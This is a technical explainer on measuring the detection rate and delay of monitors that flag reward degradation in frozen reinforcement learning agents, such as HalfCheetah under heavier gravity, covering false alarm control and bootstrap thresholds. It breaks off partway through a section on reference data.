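# Detection rate and detection delay of monitors for trained reinforcement learning agents in changed environments

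## A trained agent, a changed environment and a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that increases it. Engineers usually stop training the agent before they deploy it. If the environment then changes, the agent's performance may fall, and without further training it may not recover. A monitor is a procedure that reads a signal from the running agent and decides at each test point whether to raise an alarm. The detection rate measures how often a harmful change leads to an alarm, and the detection delay measures how long that alarm takes to arrive.

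### A cheetah under heavier gravity

The running example is HalfCheetah, a standard test problem in which a simulated two-dimensional robot with nine body parts has to run to the right as fast as it can. *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page of Gymnasium, the software library that distributes it, gives the details. At each step of 0.05 seconds, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and responds with an action of six numbers, the torques on six joints. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

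The reward for a step is the forward speed minus a control cost, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. If the cheetah advances 0.25 metres in one step, its speed is 5 metres per second. With all six torques at 0.5, the control cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.5² = 0.15, so the reward is 4.85.

An episode is one attempt at the task. It starts from a slightly random posture and velocity, lasts 1,000 steps (50 simulated seconds) and never ends early, even if the cheetah lands on its back. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Returns vary between episodes because the starting states differ, so "performance" here means the expected return, which is the average over very many episodes.

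Suppose that an agent has learned to run under normal gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and that gravity then rises by half, to 14.72. Both values come from a set of HalfCheetah variants in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025). Training under normal gravity and testing under a different gravity is an established practice. For example, *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests agents at between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal gravity. Changes in gravity also seem difficult for policies to handle, since *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that HalfCheetah policies transfer less consistently when gravity varies. The agent's 17 observations do not include gravity, so the policy still responds to the positions and velocities it receives with the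 torques that suited normal gravity.

### Why the policy stays fixed

The agent no longer learns during monitoring. In a blog post on his work with Shie Mannor, Greenberg writes that in applications that tolerate little risk, such as autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection, the agent is trained, frozen, tested and then put into production. A car that starts exploring new ways to drive with a passenger inside is itself a hazard, so the sensible response to trouble is to raise an alarm and hand control to a human driver.

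There is also a statistical reason for fixing the agent. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) point out in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this reduces the decision process to a random process with no decisions left in it. Each step of an episode then has its own probability distribution of rewards, which stays the same from one episode to the next as long as the environment does. A tester can therefore record episodes before deployment as reference data and compare later rewards with them. If the agent were still learning, its rewards would drift even in an unchanged environment, and a difference from the reference data would no longer indicate that the environment had changed. The policy need not be good, and it may choose its actions partly at random, provided the probabilities stay fixed.

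A fixed policy can still behave differently once gravity rises. Each action affects the states that follow, so the agent helps to produce its own future inputs, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, stress in presenting their benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar conditions. Under heavier gravity the cheetah may sink into postures that it rarely met in training, and the policy will respond with torques that it rarely produced. This matters to anyone who builds test runs. Mittag and colleagues edit stored recordings to imitate disturbances of the observations, but they rerun the agent live when the actions or the dynamics change, because no edit of an old recording contains the policy's reaction to the fault. (Even for a faulty sensor an edited recording is a simplification, if the policy reads that sensor.)

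### The offline and the online question

Greenberg and Mannor distinguish two problems. In the offline problem, the agent runs in a new environment for some number of steps, possibly fewer than one episode, and the tester checks once whether the rewards there are lower than in the reference data. For example, an engineer might need to check this after moving a controller from a simulator to a real robot. In the online problem, the agent keeps running, its rewards begin to fall at an unknown time, and the monitor must raise an alarm as soon as possible afterwards. Training may take millions of episodes, but Greenberg and Mannor want the alarm within tens of episodes, or within less than one episode for critical failures.

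Only the online problem has a detection delay. At every test point, an online monitor tests whether performance has begun to fall. It can raise an alarm without estimating the exact step at which the fall began.

Descriptions of both problems use terms from hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is the default assumption, which a test either rejects or fails to reject. For the cheetah, the null hypothesis is that the new rewards come from the same distribution as the reference data. If the test fails to reject it, gravity may still have changed, because there may be too little data to detect the change.

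The significance level, α, is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is true. A tester who sets α at 5% accepts a false alarm in about one in twenty comparisons when the environment has not changed.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. It depends on how far the rewards have fallen and how much data the test uses, and it decreases when the tester lowers α. Greenberg and Mannor call 1 − α the "significance" and write β for the power, whereas most textbooks use β for the probability of a miss.

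An online monitor runs such a test repeatedly, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor therefore limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole stretch of unchanged episodes. In HalfCheetah, the limit is 5% per 50 episodes. The detection rate over a stretch of changed episodes corresponds to the power of a single test.

### What a monitor reads

Mittag and colleagues record a run as a sequence of entries, one per step. Each entry contains the observed state, action, reward, next state and a flag for the end of the episode. The observed state, action and next state together form a transition. Their detectors learn what is normal from undisturbed runs. After that, they receive only the record of a run and have no access to the simulator.

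Many monitors read only part of the record of observations, actions and rewards. Greenberg and Mannor's tests use only the rewards, so they need no model of the environment and no access to its states. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) compares two monitors on trained HalfCheetah agents. One reads the rewards, and the other reads observations, actions and the resulting observations, but no rewards. Some monitors read data from inside the agent, such as the one in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), which reads the internal activations of robot policies that take a written instruction.

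Rewards measure performance directly, but they can be slow or noisy, and a deployed system may not compute them. Observations and transitions may reveal heavier gravity sooner, because gravity acts on every movement. But a change in them does not establish that performance has fallen, because unusual inputs need not cause failure, as Jadhav and colleagues remark.

### The timeline of a run

A single test run for the cheetah looks like this.

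```
 reference data     unchanged running    changed running
 gravity 9.81       gravity 9.81         gravity 14.72
|-----------------||-------------------|---------------x--------------|
                   monitoring          onset           alarm          end
                   starts


|<--- delay --->|


|<---- evaluation horizon ---->|
```

The tester first records the reference data and uses them to set up the monitor and its alarm threshold. Monitoring then starts in the unchanged environment. The onset is the step at which gravity changes, and the evaluation horizon is how long the tester observes the run after onset. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) formally defines the alarm time as the first time the monitor's score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. That paper measures the alarm time from the start of the episode because it deals with the failure of a single robot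 episode. For a changed environment, the tester must measure it from the onset.

Suppose gravity rises at the start of episode 21 and the evaluation horizon is 50 episodes, through the end of episode 70. Five invented runs cover the possible outcomes.

| Run | Gravity | First alarm | Outcome | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises at episode 21 | episode 12 | false alarm | none |
| B | rises at episode 21 | halfway through episode 24 | detection | 3,500 steps |
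| C | rises at episode 21 | none | miss | more than 50,000 steps |
| D | never changes | none | correct silence | none |
| E | never changes | episode 40 | false alarm | none |

The detection rate is calculated over changed runs that had no alarm before onset. It is the share of these runs in which the monitor raises an alarm within the evaluation horizon. Run B counts as a success and run C as a failure. Run A is excluded because its alarm came before onset, and runs D and E count toward the false alarm rate. The detection delay is the time from onset to the first alarm after it. Run C has no such alarm, so the tester knows only that its delay exceeds the time observed.

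An alarm after the onset may be due to chance. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes and the change in gravity does not affect its signal, it would still raise an alarm in about 5% of the changed runs, and each of those alarms would count as a detection. A detection rate therefore means little without the monitor's false alarm rate.

Published experiments arrange the timeline differently. Greenberg and Mannor record their reference data separately and place a random sample of unchanged episodes before each changed block, so that the monitor's lookback window (the recent data it bases its decision on) is full when the change occurs. Hafez and colleagues change the environment at episode 15 and compute each monitor's normal range from the earlier episodes. These unchanged episodes also serve as the reference data, a monitor can raise an alarm only on windows after the change,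 and a run like A cannot occur.

### Why single rewards are not independent samples

Most textbook tests assume that data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no value carries information about another and all values come from the same distribution. Rewards within an episode violate both assumptions. The cheetah starts almost at rest and has to pick up speed, so its first rewards follow a different distribution from its later ones. A stumble at one step leaves the body slow or badly placed for the next, so neighbouring rewards are correlated.

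Greenberg and Mannor measured the rewards of a fixed HalfCheetah agent over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, averaging them over intervals of 25 steps to get 40 values per episode. The variance of the rewards changed during the episode and had not settled by its end. Correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of steps, and their strength depended on where in the episode the two steps lay as well as on how far apart they were.

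A tester who counts time steps as independent samples risks raising too many false alarms, as a simplified calculation shows. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single reward, and suppose that the tester averages the 1,000 rewards of one episode. If the rewards were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of σ/√1000, about 0.032σ, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm when the average fell more than 0.052σ below its expected value. Suppose instead that the rewards come in four blocks of 250 steps, identical within a block and independent between blocks. The episode then holds only four independent values, and its average has a standard deviation of σ/√4 = 0.5σ. If the average is normally distributed, the same test would raise a false alarm in about 46% of episodes in an unchanged environment. Correlations between real rewards are less crude than in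 this example.

Whole episodes are a different matter. After 1,000 steps the simulator resets the cheetah and draws a fresh random starting state, and the fixed policy carries nothing over from the previous attempt. Greenberg and Mannor build this into their definition of an episodic signal. For K complete episodes of T steps, the joint probability density of all the rewards is a product with one factor per episode:

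$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{KT})=\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} f_T(x_{kT+1},\dots,x_{kT+T})$$

The density f_T is the same for every episode and allows any dependence among the T rewards within an episode. If the last episode is unfinished, the steps seen so far add one more factor.

The simplest way to use this structure is to reduce each episode to its average reward and run a standard test on the averages. This is valid, but the monitor has to wait for an episode to finish, and it discards the information in the reference data about how noisy the reward is at each step. Greenberg and Mannor's own tests use that information and can raise an alarm in the middle of an episode.

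The assumption that episodes are independent is most reliable in a simulator that resets fully between them. On a physical robot, a warm motor or wet weather can carry over from one episode to the next, which makes consecutive episodes similar even when nothing has changed that should raise an alarm. Some systems never reset. For these, Greenberg and Mannor suggest using recordings from other instances of the same system as reference data, with each machine's whole working life treated as one episode.

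## Which environment changes count as degradation

When gravity increases by half and the cheetah slows down, the physics, the recorded data and the return all change, so an alarm is clearly correct. Many other changes affect only one or two of the three. A tester therefore has to decide whether an alarm should signal a change in physics, data or return before counting correct alarms.

### Three possible targets

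A change in distribution is a change in the probability distribution of the data recorded under the fixed policy. A change in dynamics is a change in how the physical system responds to at least one combination of state and action, even if the agent never encounters that combination. A degradation is a fall in the agent's expected return. The five cases below differ in which of these they involve.

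| Change | Distribution changes | Dynamics change | Return falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity rises and the cheetah slows down | yes | yes | yes |
| The body gets slightly heavier and the return stays the same | yes | yes | no |
| Each unit of torque costs more reward | yes, in the rewards only | no | yes |
| A sensor becomes noisier and the agent copes | yes | no | no |
| A motor that the agent never uses weakens | no | yes | no |

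If the record includes the rewards, a fall in expected return implies a change in distribution, because rewards with an unchanged distribution have the same expected sum. The distribution can also change without a fall in expected return, as the heavier body and the noisier sensor show.

Published experiments differ in which changes a monitor should detect. Mittag and colleagues label every step after the onset as anomalous, regardless of the return. Greenberg and Mannor look for lower rewards, but they note that a tester could adapt their set-up to detect any change, since an improvement may also be a reason to train the agent further. If a monitor raises an alarm after the cheetah's body gets heavier without lowering the return, the alarm is correct by the labels of Mittag and colleagues but false for a tester who wants to detect only degradation.

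### Measuring the return lost

Let J₀ be the expected return in the unchanged environment and J₁ the expected return of the same fixed agent after the change. The size of the degradation is the return lost, either raw (L) or as a share of the unchanged return (ℓ):

$$L = J_0 - J_1, \qquad \ell = \frac{J_0 - J_1}{|J_0|}$$

The size of the physical change is a poor guide to either number. Take a cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second with a control cost of 0.15 per step, so that its return is 4,850. If the action cost rises by 30%, the policy makes exactly the same movements, because it does not read the rewards. The cost per step becomes 0.195 and the return 4,805. The agent has lost 45 points, or 0.9%. If a 30% rise in gravity made the same agent fall on its back early in every episode, it would lose nearly everything. (A monitor that reads only observations and actions could not detect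 the higher action cost at all, since neither of them changes.)

If a designer adds a constant to every reward, the share of the return lost changes, although the raw loss stays the same. In Pendulum, where the agent has to hold a pole upright, the reward is a penalty for angle, speed and torque, so returns are negative and a share of the return means little. It helps to divide the loss by the gap between the trained agent's return and that of an agent acting at random. If the trained agent scores −150 and the random one −1,200, a drop to −300 in the changed environment is a loss of 150 out of 1,050 points, or 14% of what training gained.

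A tester should estimate the loss from separate, long recordings, because the monitored runs are usually too short. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 5,000 HalfCheetah episodes per scenario to plot how the rewards fell. If returns have a standard deviation of 200, then with 5,000 episodes before the change and 5,000 after it, the estimated loss has a standard error of 200 × √(2/5,000) = 4 points, so a loss of 45 points is easy to detect. With 50 episodes before and 50 after, the standard error is 40 points, nearly as large as the loss.

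Almost any change shifts the expected return a little, so the tester also needs to set the smallest loss that should trigger an alarm. The formal model in Greenberg and Mannor includes such a minimum, but their optimal test for a drop that is equal at every time step is the same whatever the minimum is, and they leave tests that tolerate a small degradation to future work. If a loss of 2% is acceptable, the tester has to apply that threshold when sorting changes into harmful and harmless.

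### Families of change

The table lists the main types of environment change and how two published test suites set the severity of each. Greenberg and Mannor scale a physical quantity directly. Mittag and colleagues use a simulated lunar lander and set the severity of each fault with a number σ between 0 and 1.

| Change | Acts on | How the severity is set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action cost | rewards | percentage of the normal cost | Greenberg and Mannor |
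| Mass, gravity, limb length | dynamics | percentage of the normal value | Greenberg and Mannor |
| Action noise | executed actions | standard deviation as a percentage of the range of valid actions | Greenberg and Mannor |
| Sensor noise | readings | standard deviation equal to σ times the reading's own | Mittag and colleagues |
| Sensor dropout | readings | each reading becomes zero with probability 0.8σ | Mittag and colleagues |
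| Delayed observations | readings | readings are 10σ steps old, rounded up | Mittag and colleagues |
| Stuck actuator | executed actions | an old action repeats more often as σ rises, and always at σ = 1 | Mittag and colleagues |
| Abrupt dynamics change | dynamics | the state's movement in each step grows by a factor of 1 + 1.5σ | Mittag and colleagues |
| Gradual dynamics change | dynamics | the same factor, reached in a straight line over 200 steps | Mittag and colleagues |

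None of these changes is a degradation by definition. Greenberg and Mannor say that their own scenarios are not necessarily harder to act in, and that they expect a loss only because nobody has retrained the agent for them. A pole of a different length may be just as easy to balance for an agent trained on it. The loss depends on both the agent and the change, so the tester has to measure it again for every new agent.

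The timing of the loss also differs between changes. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found that some changes lowered rewards by a similar amount throughout the episode, while others lowered them mostly in certain parts of it. When a change is gradual, the loss grows from episode to episode or, with a ramp of 200 steps, within a single episode. There may be no loss to detect just after the onset, so part of the measured delay is due to the change rather than the monitor.

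### Graded severity and harmless changes

A test set cannot distinguish between monitors if every change is so drastic that all reasonable monitors detect it, or so small that they all miss it. The useful severities lie between these extremes and are hard to know in advance, so the tester should run each family of changes at several severities and report the detection rate against the return lost at each one.

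Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) used such a grid in an early benchmark, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they set each of five physical quantities to 18 values between a tenth and ten times the default. In Pendulum, they used eight values per quantity, from a twentieth to twenty times the default. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with noise, blur or coarse pixels at five levels. They ran the trained agent in these versions and tested their detectors on the ones in which it failed.

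The detectors were three ways of measuring how uncertain the agent's neural network is, and the score was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen observation from the changed environment looks more suspicious to the detector than one from the original; 0.5 is guessing. For one detector, the mean AUC on Pong rose from 0.68 to 0.74 to 0.82 over the three strongest levels of Gaussian noise. Over the three strongest levels of motion blur, it went from about 0.70 to 0.67 and stayed there. More of a fault does not always make it easier to detect, and a test at a single severity would have missed this. (The paper's headline figures are best results over five trials. For CartPole under eight times normal gravity the best AUC was 0.992, but the mean was 0.824.)

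Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first check where the agent fails, which is sound practice because it ties the test to performance. But their benchmark has two gaps as a test of degradation. In the two physical tasks, the mildest changes halve or double a parameter, so the benchmark omits smaller changes like the 50% increase in gravity in the cheetah example. They also test only on changes that make the agent fail, so they cannot count alarms after harmless changes.

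Alarms after harmless changes can determine which monitor is useful. In a hypothetical set of 100 environment changes, 20 reduce the return and 80 are harmless. Monitors A and B each raise an alarm after 18 of the 20 harmful changes, a detection rate of 90%, and each has a 5% false alarm rate when nothing changes. Monitor A reacts to any unusual data and also raises an alarm after 72 of the harmless changes. Monitor B reacts to falling rewards and raises an alarm after 4 of the harmless changes. Real degradations account for 18 of A's 90 alarms after changes and 18 of B's 22.

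Testers measure the false alarm rate in the unchanged environment, so it does not show this difference. The test set therefore needs changes that do not affect the return and changes that raise it, such as a lower action cost. Testers should report the share of these runs with an alarm separately. For a tester who wants to detect any change at all, a higher share is better.

### Edited recordings and live runs

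It is much cheaper to edit a stored run than to rerun the agent, and for one family the edit is exact. When the action cost changes, the fixed policy acts as before, so the tester can take the recorded torques and recompute the rewards. (This assumes that the episode does not end early because of the rewards.)

An actuator or dynamics fault has to be applied during a live run, because the policy reacts to its effects. When Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator in a live run, they record the commanded action in the data given to the detectors and store the executed action separately. A monitor that received both could detect the fault just by comparing them.

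Editing a recording to simulate a sensor fault gives an exact result if the policy does not use the faulty reading, for example because only a logging system uses the sensor. Otherwise, the error depends on how strongly the policy would have responded to the bad reading.

An edited recording and a live run can differ greatly under the same sensor fault. For example, a robot has been standing one metre to the side of its line, and at each step it corrects 80% of the distance it reads. With a working sensor, the distance goes 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on. If the readings arrive two steps late, an edited recording contains the same smooth numbers, shifted by two steps. In a live run, the robot keeps correcting an error it has already removed. It overshoots to −1.56 metres, swings back to 2.15, then to −3.20, and the swings keep growing.

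The edited recording gives the monitor data from a calm approach where there should be violent swings. It also keeps the rewards of a healthy run, so the measured loss in return is zero whatever the fault. Testers therefore need a live run to measure degradation from a fault in a sensor that the policy reads. An edited recording is good enough for testing whether a monitor detects corrupted readings before they have had any effect.

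### A shorter pendulum

In one of Greenberg and Mannor's Pendulum scenarios, the pole becomes shorter. The mean reward rises, probably because a shorter pole takes less torque to lift. But the rewards get worse at certain time steps, and their tests raise an alarm.

The reason is that these tests give most weight to time steps at which the reward is normally steady. In Pendulum, the variance of the reward at one step can be 100,000 times that at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change raises the mean reward by 0.5 at each of the first 90 steps of an episode, where the standard deviation is 3, and lowers it by 0.01 at each of the last 110 steps, where the standard deviation is 0.01. The mean return rises by 45 − 1.1 = 43.9. If the steps are independent, that is about 1.5 standard deviations of the return. But if each reward is weighted by one over its variance, the mean total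 falls by more than ten of its own standard deviations. A test on the weighted total therefore raises an alarm almost every time, even though the mean return has risen.

Greenberg and Mannor count this as a strength because the monitor detects a slight change before it becomes harmful. That may well be true if the pole keeps getting shorter, but in their scenario the new length is fixed, so the alarm prevents no later damage. Under the definition of degradation as a fall in expected return, this is a false alarm, and the shorter pole is a beneficial change. A tester who cares mainly about how steadily the pole stands once it is upright could define the return over those steps alone, which would make the alarm correct. Either definition of the return is defensible if the tester chooses it before looking at the results.

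A longer pole can lower the mean reward while slightly raising the reward at the heavily weighted steps, so a test that relies on the weights can miss a real degradation.

### Changes that no passive monitor can detect

A robot may leave some joints unused in its present task. If the motor of such a joint weakens, nothing in the record changes until a later task needs it. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. Formally, a change at time τ is dormant under the deployed policy π₀ if complete runs have the same probability distribution in the old and the new system, up to every time T before the next task arrives at time R:

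$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{old},T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{new},T} \quad \text{for all } T \in \{\tau,\dots,R-1\}$$

A change to the environment leaves the distribution of states and actions the same if the policy has zero probability of reaching any state-action pair to which the original and changed systems respond differently. When the change begins, the state has the same distribution in both systems, and the policy chooses its action by the same rule. Both systems respond alike to every pair that can occur, so the next state also has the same distribution, and so on to the end of the run. In Nguyen and Huynh's main example, a fault multiplies one component of the action by a factor below 1. If the policy always sets that component to zero, the fault has no effect.

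No monitor can then use the recorded run to distinguish the changed system from the original, however long it waits. Its probability of raising an alarm is the same with and without the change, so its detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate. If rewards depend only on states and actions, the agent also loses no return in its current task. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore correct if it is meant to detect degradation, but if it is meant to detect changes in dynamics, it has missed one that passive monitoring cannot detect.

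Exact dormancy is a strict condition, but nearly dormant changes behave similarly. Suppose the policy enters the affected region in 1% of episodes. The probability that it does so at least once in 50 episodes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Until then the two systems produce identical data, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate over those 50 episodes cannot have a detection rate above roughly 44%.

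The remedy is to deliberately take actions that the policy would not. Nguyen and Huynh tested this on six simulated robots, including HalfCheetah. Instead of running, their cheetah follows a passive policy that sends short pulses to one of its six actuators. In 80% of trials, one of the other five drops to 35% of its strength at a random round between 10 and 20. Running would normally use all six joints and reveal the weakness. A new task, which may need the weak actuator, arrives between rounds 35 and 45. Every five rounds, the tester may send an eight-step test pulse to any actuator. The method compares the response with predictions for a healthy actuator and a weakened one, then updates the probability of a fault in each place. It picks the next pulse by how much it should reduce the expected error relative to the penalty for sending it. Nguyen and Huynh set the alarm threshold on 2,000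 unchanged trials, aiming for a 5% chance of any false alarm in a trial.

On HalfCheetah, their method detected 75% of the faults. The best of the seven other ways of choosing pulses detected 33.5%, and choosing at random detected 8.5%. That is barely more than the 5% that a passive monitor would detect by chance, according to the argument above (the comparison did not include a passive monitor). On the Swimmer robot, which has only one suspect actuator, every method detected at least 99% of the faults. On the Humanoid, which has 16, their method detected 16.5% and the best alternative 24%. With three to seven pulses between the fault and the new task, no method can try all 16 actuators even once. Probing makes detection possible, but the detection rate depends on the number of suspect actuators and the number of pulses the schedule allows.

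Later performance improved less than the detection rates would lead one to expect. Nguyen and Huynh score the later tasks from 0 to 1, where 1 means the robot follows the intended movement perfectly. On HalfCheetah the average was 0.987 with their method and 0.962 with random pulses, because a single weak actuator spoils only the tasks that depend on it. Each pulse also starts from a saved reset state and interrupts the robot's work for eight steps, so a detection rate from active probing is comparable with a passive one only if the tester reports the interruptions alongside it.

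## Giving every monitor the same false alarm rate

A monitor can score well without using any data. If a monitor raises an alarm at random with a probability of 10% at the end of every episode, and the environment changes after 20 episodes, about 12% of runs reach the change without an alarm. In 99.5% of those runs, the monitor raises an alarm within the next 50 episodes, with an average delay of about 10 episodes. If alarms can only come after the change, as in the experiment of Hafez and colleagues, a monitor that raises an alarm at every test point has a detection rate of 100% and the shortest delay that the test points allow.

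Any monitor detects more changes, and detects them sooner, if the tester loosens its alarm threshold. A comparison therefore has to give all monitors the same false alarm rate, which fixed rules for setting the threshold do not ensure. For example, one detector in the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues uses the highest score on held-out normal data as its threshold, so its false alarm rate depends on how much data they held out.

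### Per-test error, false alarm rate and average run length

The per-test error is the significance level of a single test. The false alarm rate is the probability of at least one alarm within a stated number of unchanged episodes. The rate is meaningful only with that number, because a monitor that runs long enough will usually raise a false alarm.

Research on change detection more often uses the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) define it this way in *E-detectors* and call its reciprocal the "false alarm rate", which is not the probability used here.

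The two quantities are easy to convert if the hazard is constant, meaning that an alarm-free monitor has the same probability q of a false alarm in every new episode. Then

$$P(\text{false alarm within } m \text{ episodes}) = 1-(1-q)^m, \qquad \text{average run length} = \frac{1}{q}$$

For a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes, q is 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.00103, and the average run length is about 975 episodes. The cheetah's episodes last 50 simulated seconds, so this is an average of one false alarm every 13.5 hours of running. A rate of 5% per 30 episodes gives an average run length of about 585 episodes and a false alarm rate of 8.2% over 50 episodes. Two monitors with a 5% false alarm rate may therefore not be comparable if their rates are measured over different numbers of episodes.

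The hazard is rarely exactly constant. If the lookback window is full when monitoring starts, the first test adds its full per-test error, while later tests add less because they partly repeat earlier ones. If the score starts at zero and has to build up, as in CUSUM, the hazard is low at first.

The average run length can hide large differences of this kind. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that it constrains only a mean, so the probability of a false alarm can be spread very unevenly over time. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm in episode 1 with probability one half, and otherwise in episode 1,949, has an average run length of 975 episodes. This is the same as for the constant-hazard monitor above, but half of all unchanged runs have a false alarm in the first episode.

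Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, rules out such monitors with an extra condition. For a target average run length γ, the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations must be at most n/γ, for every n. If γ is 975 and each episode counts as one observation, the limit is 0.1% for the first episode and 5.1% for the first 50. The condition also matters for delays, because a short delay at a given average run length does not show that a monitor is good. Ramdas constructs an example in which evidence for the change cannot grow at any positive rate, yet a rule that meets its target average run length almost exactly has a worst-case mean delay of at most two observations. Comparing monitors at the same probability of a false alarm within a stated number of episodes is therefore safer, especially when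 the test runs are short.

### Thousands of tests in one run

Greenberg and Mannor test many times per episode so that an alarm can come early. Each time, they use both a short and a long lookback window, which further increases the number of tests. The short window detects a large loss of reward quickly, and the long one contains enough data to reveal a small loss.

| Environment | Test points per episode | Lookback windows (episodes) | Episodes monitored | Tests | Average run length at 5% (episodes) |
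|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 3 and 30 | 30 | 1,200 | 585 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 5 and 50 | 50 | 4,000 | 975 |
| Humanoid | 10 | 3 and 30 | 30 | 600 | 585 |

The last column assumes a constant hazard. If k tests are independent and each has a false alarm probability α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 5%, a run of 1,200 tests in the unchanged Pendulum environment would almost certainly contain a false alarm. Even with α at 0.1%, the probability would be 70%.

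The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For Pendulum, this gives 0.05/1,200, or about 0.004% per test. The probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' individual false alarm probabilities, so the overall rate stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other.

That sum is exact only if no two tests ever raise a false alarm in the same run. But consecutive tests on the 30-episode window share nearly all of their roughly 600 reward values, so if one raises a false alarm, the next probably will too. If all 1,200 tests always agreed, the false alarm rate would be 0.004% instead of the permitted 5%.

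The strictness of the Bonferroni correction makes the monitor miss more changes. Suppose the 1,200 overlapping tests are equivalent to 60 independent ones and the test statistic is normally distributed. A threshold 3.14 standard deviations below the expected value would then keep the false alarm rate at 5%, but the Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 3.93 standard deviations below. To reach the stricter threshold, a loss of reward has to be 25% larger, or the monitor needs about 57% more data to detect the same loss.

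Clinical trials have a similar problem when researchers analyse the data several times before the end, and statisticians have found less wasteful ways to divide the permitted error among the analyses. Greenberg and Mannor could not use the standard calculations, which assume independent and normally distributed data, but they kept the statistician Stuart Pocock's idea of giving every test the same threshold. Trial designers often prefer stricter thresholds early on, to save most of the permitted error for the final analysis. A monitor in continuous use has no final analysis, so equal thresholds suit it well.

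### A threshold from resampled episodes

Greenberg and Mannor's alternative is BFAR ("bootstrap for false alarm rate control"). A bootstrap estimates how a quantity varies by repeatedly drawing samples from recorded data. BFAR draws whole episodes, which preserves the dependence between rewards within an episode.

The monitor first needs a p-value for every test, which measures how unusual the recent rewards would be in an unchanged environment. To obtain one, the tester draws B stretches of reference data of the same length as the lookback window and calculates the test statistic (the mean reward, for example) for each. If c of these values are as low as the observed one or lower, the p-value is

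$$p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

BFAR then determines how small a p-value must be to trigger an alarm. The steps below are for HalfCheetah, with a longest window of 50 episodes and 50 episodes of monitoring.

1. Draw 100 whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and join them into one artificial unchanged run.
2. Use the first 50 episodes only to fill the lookback windows. Over the other 50, carry out all 4,000 tests that the monitor would carry out in use, without stopping at an alarm.
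3. Keep the smallest of the 4,000 p-values.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, with new episodes each time.
5. Set the alarm threshold at the 5% quantile of the smallest p-values, the value that 5% of them fall below.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 runs and the smallest p-value falls below 0.0008 in 50 of them. A run contains a false alarm if and only if its smallest p-value is below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.0008 would give false alarms in exactly those 50 runs, or 5%. The tester doesn't have to work out how the 4,000 tests depend on each other, because the simulated tests overlap just as the real ones do. This is why BFAR avoids the strictness of the Bonferroni correction.

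The procedure also makes monitors comparable. It works with any test statistic, and Greenberg and Mannor used it to set the false alarm rate of all six tests in their experiments. A monitor that combines several statistics or windows has more chances to produce a small p-value in each simulated run, so BFAR sets a stricter threshold for each of that monitor's tests.

The calculation took about 30 minutes per environment and statistic on one processor core, and the tester needs to do it only once, before deployment. It runs one bootstrap inside another, but the p-values of all simulated runs can share the same stored distributions, which reduces the computation. HalfCheetah needs only 80 distributions, one for each combination of 40 test points within the episode and two windows.

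No p-value can be lower than 1/(B+1), which can prevent the monitor from ever raising an alarm. If more than 5% of the simulated runs contain a test with this lowest possible value, the threshold, which is the 5% quantile, also equals 1/(B+1). An alarm requires a p-value below the threshold, so none can occur. For 1,200 independent tests, the threshold would have to be about 0.000043, and B would have to exceed 23,000. Overlapping tests need fewer samples. Greenberg and Mannor's program stops with an error if it detects this failure. The tester can then increase B, accept a higher false alarm rate or shorten the period to which the rate applies. A change to the rate or the period has to apply to every monitor, because it changes the basis of the comparison.

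### When episodes are not independent

Drawing episodes at random removes any similarity between neighbouring episodes. When neighbouring real episodes are similar, as on a physical robot in changing weather, the simulated runs vary less than the real ones.

For example, suppose a robot's returns vary between episodes within a day with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the weather shifts all of a day's returns together with a standard deviation of 50. The monitor averages the returns of 50 episodes from the same day. If the tester draws single episodes from many days, the weather mostly averages out, and the average of 50 episodes has a standard deviation of about 29 points. The monitor's average has a standard deviation of about 57 because its episodes share the same weather. A single test set to a 5% false alarm rate would therefore raise a false alarm about 20% of the time. Drawing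 whole days would avoid this error, provided the reference data cover enough days.

### How much reference data is enough

The bootstrap assumes that the reference data represent the unchanged environment exactly. If the recorded episodes happen to be better than usual, every later episode will look slightly worse than it should, and resampling the recorded episodes will not reveal this error.

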